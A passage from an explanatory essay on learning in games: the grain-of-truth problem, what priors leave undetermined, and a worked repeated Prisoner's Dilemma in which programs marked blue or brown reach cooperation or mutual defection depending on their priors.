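The experiments don't solve the grain of truth problem, because the model picks the opponent's strategy from a menu that Kang wrote. Each menu is short, and its strategies don't randomize, so one unexpected action rules a strategy out. In general, the true strategy of an opponent that uses this procedure is to sample from its own menu and respond. Kang points out that this is still a single fixed rule, however much the opponent's beliefs change. But the agent's menu has to contain that rule, and the theorem assumes that it does without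 showing how to construct such a menu.

### What learning leaves to the prior

In a one-shot game, players have no chance to learn about each other. A, whose prior gave the true strategy a probability of 0.01, could make up to six bad predictions, and the only prediction in a one-shot game might be one of them. Experience with other opponents helps only if the player already has reason to think the new opponent resembles the earlier ones.

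Even in an endless game, learning doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose programs with blue and brown marks play the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. As in the earlier ten-round game, a program expects its opponent to be either a defector or a conditional cooperator, and assigns probability w to the conditional cooperator.

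- Cooperating until the opponent defects is worth 50 against a conditional cooperator and 18 against a defector.
- Always defecting is worth 28 against a conditional cooperator and 20 against a defector.

Cooperation is better if w is above 1/12. Suppose every program sets w to 0.5 when both programs are blue and to 0.05 when either is brown. Two blue programs then cooperate forever, and each gets 50. If either is brown, both defect forever, and each gets 20. In both cases, the priors give positive probability to the strategies the programs use, and play is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. After one round of mutual defection, each program is correctly certain that its opponent always defects.
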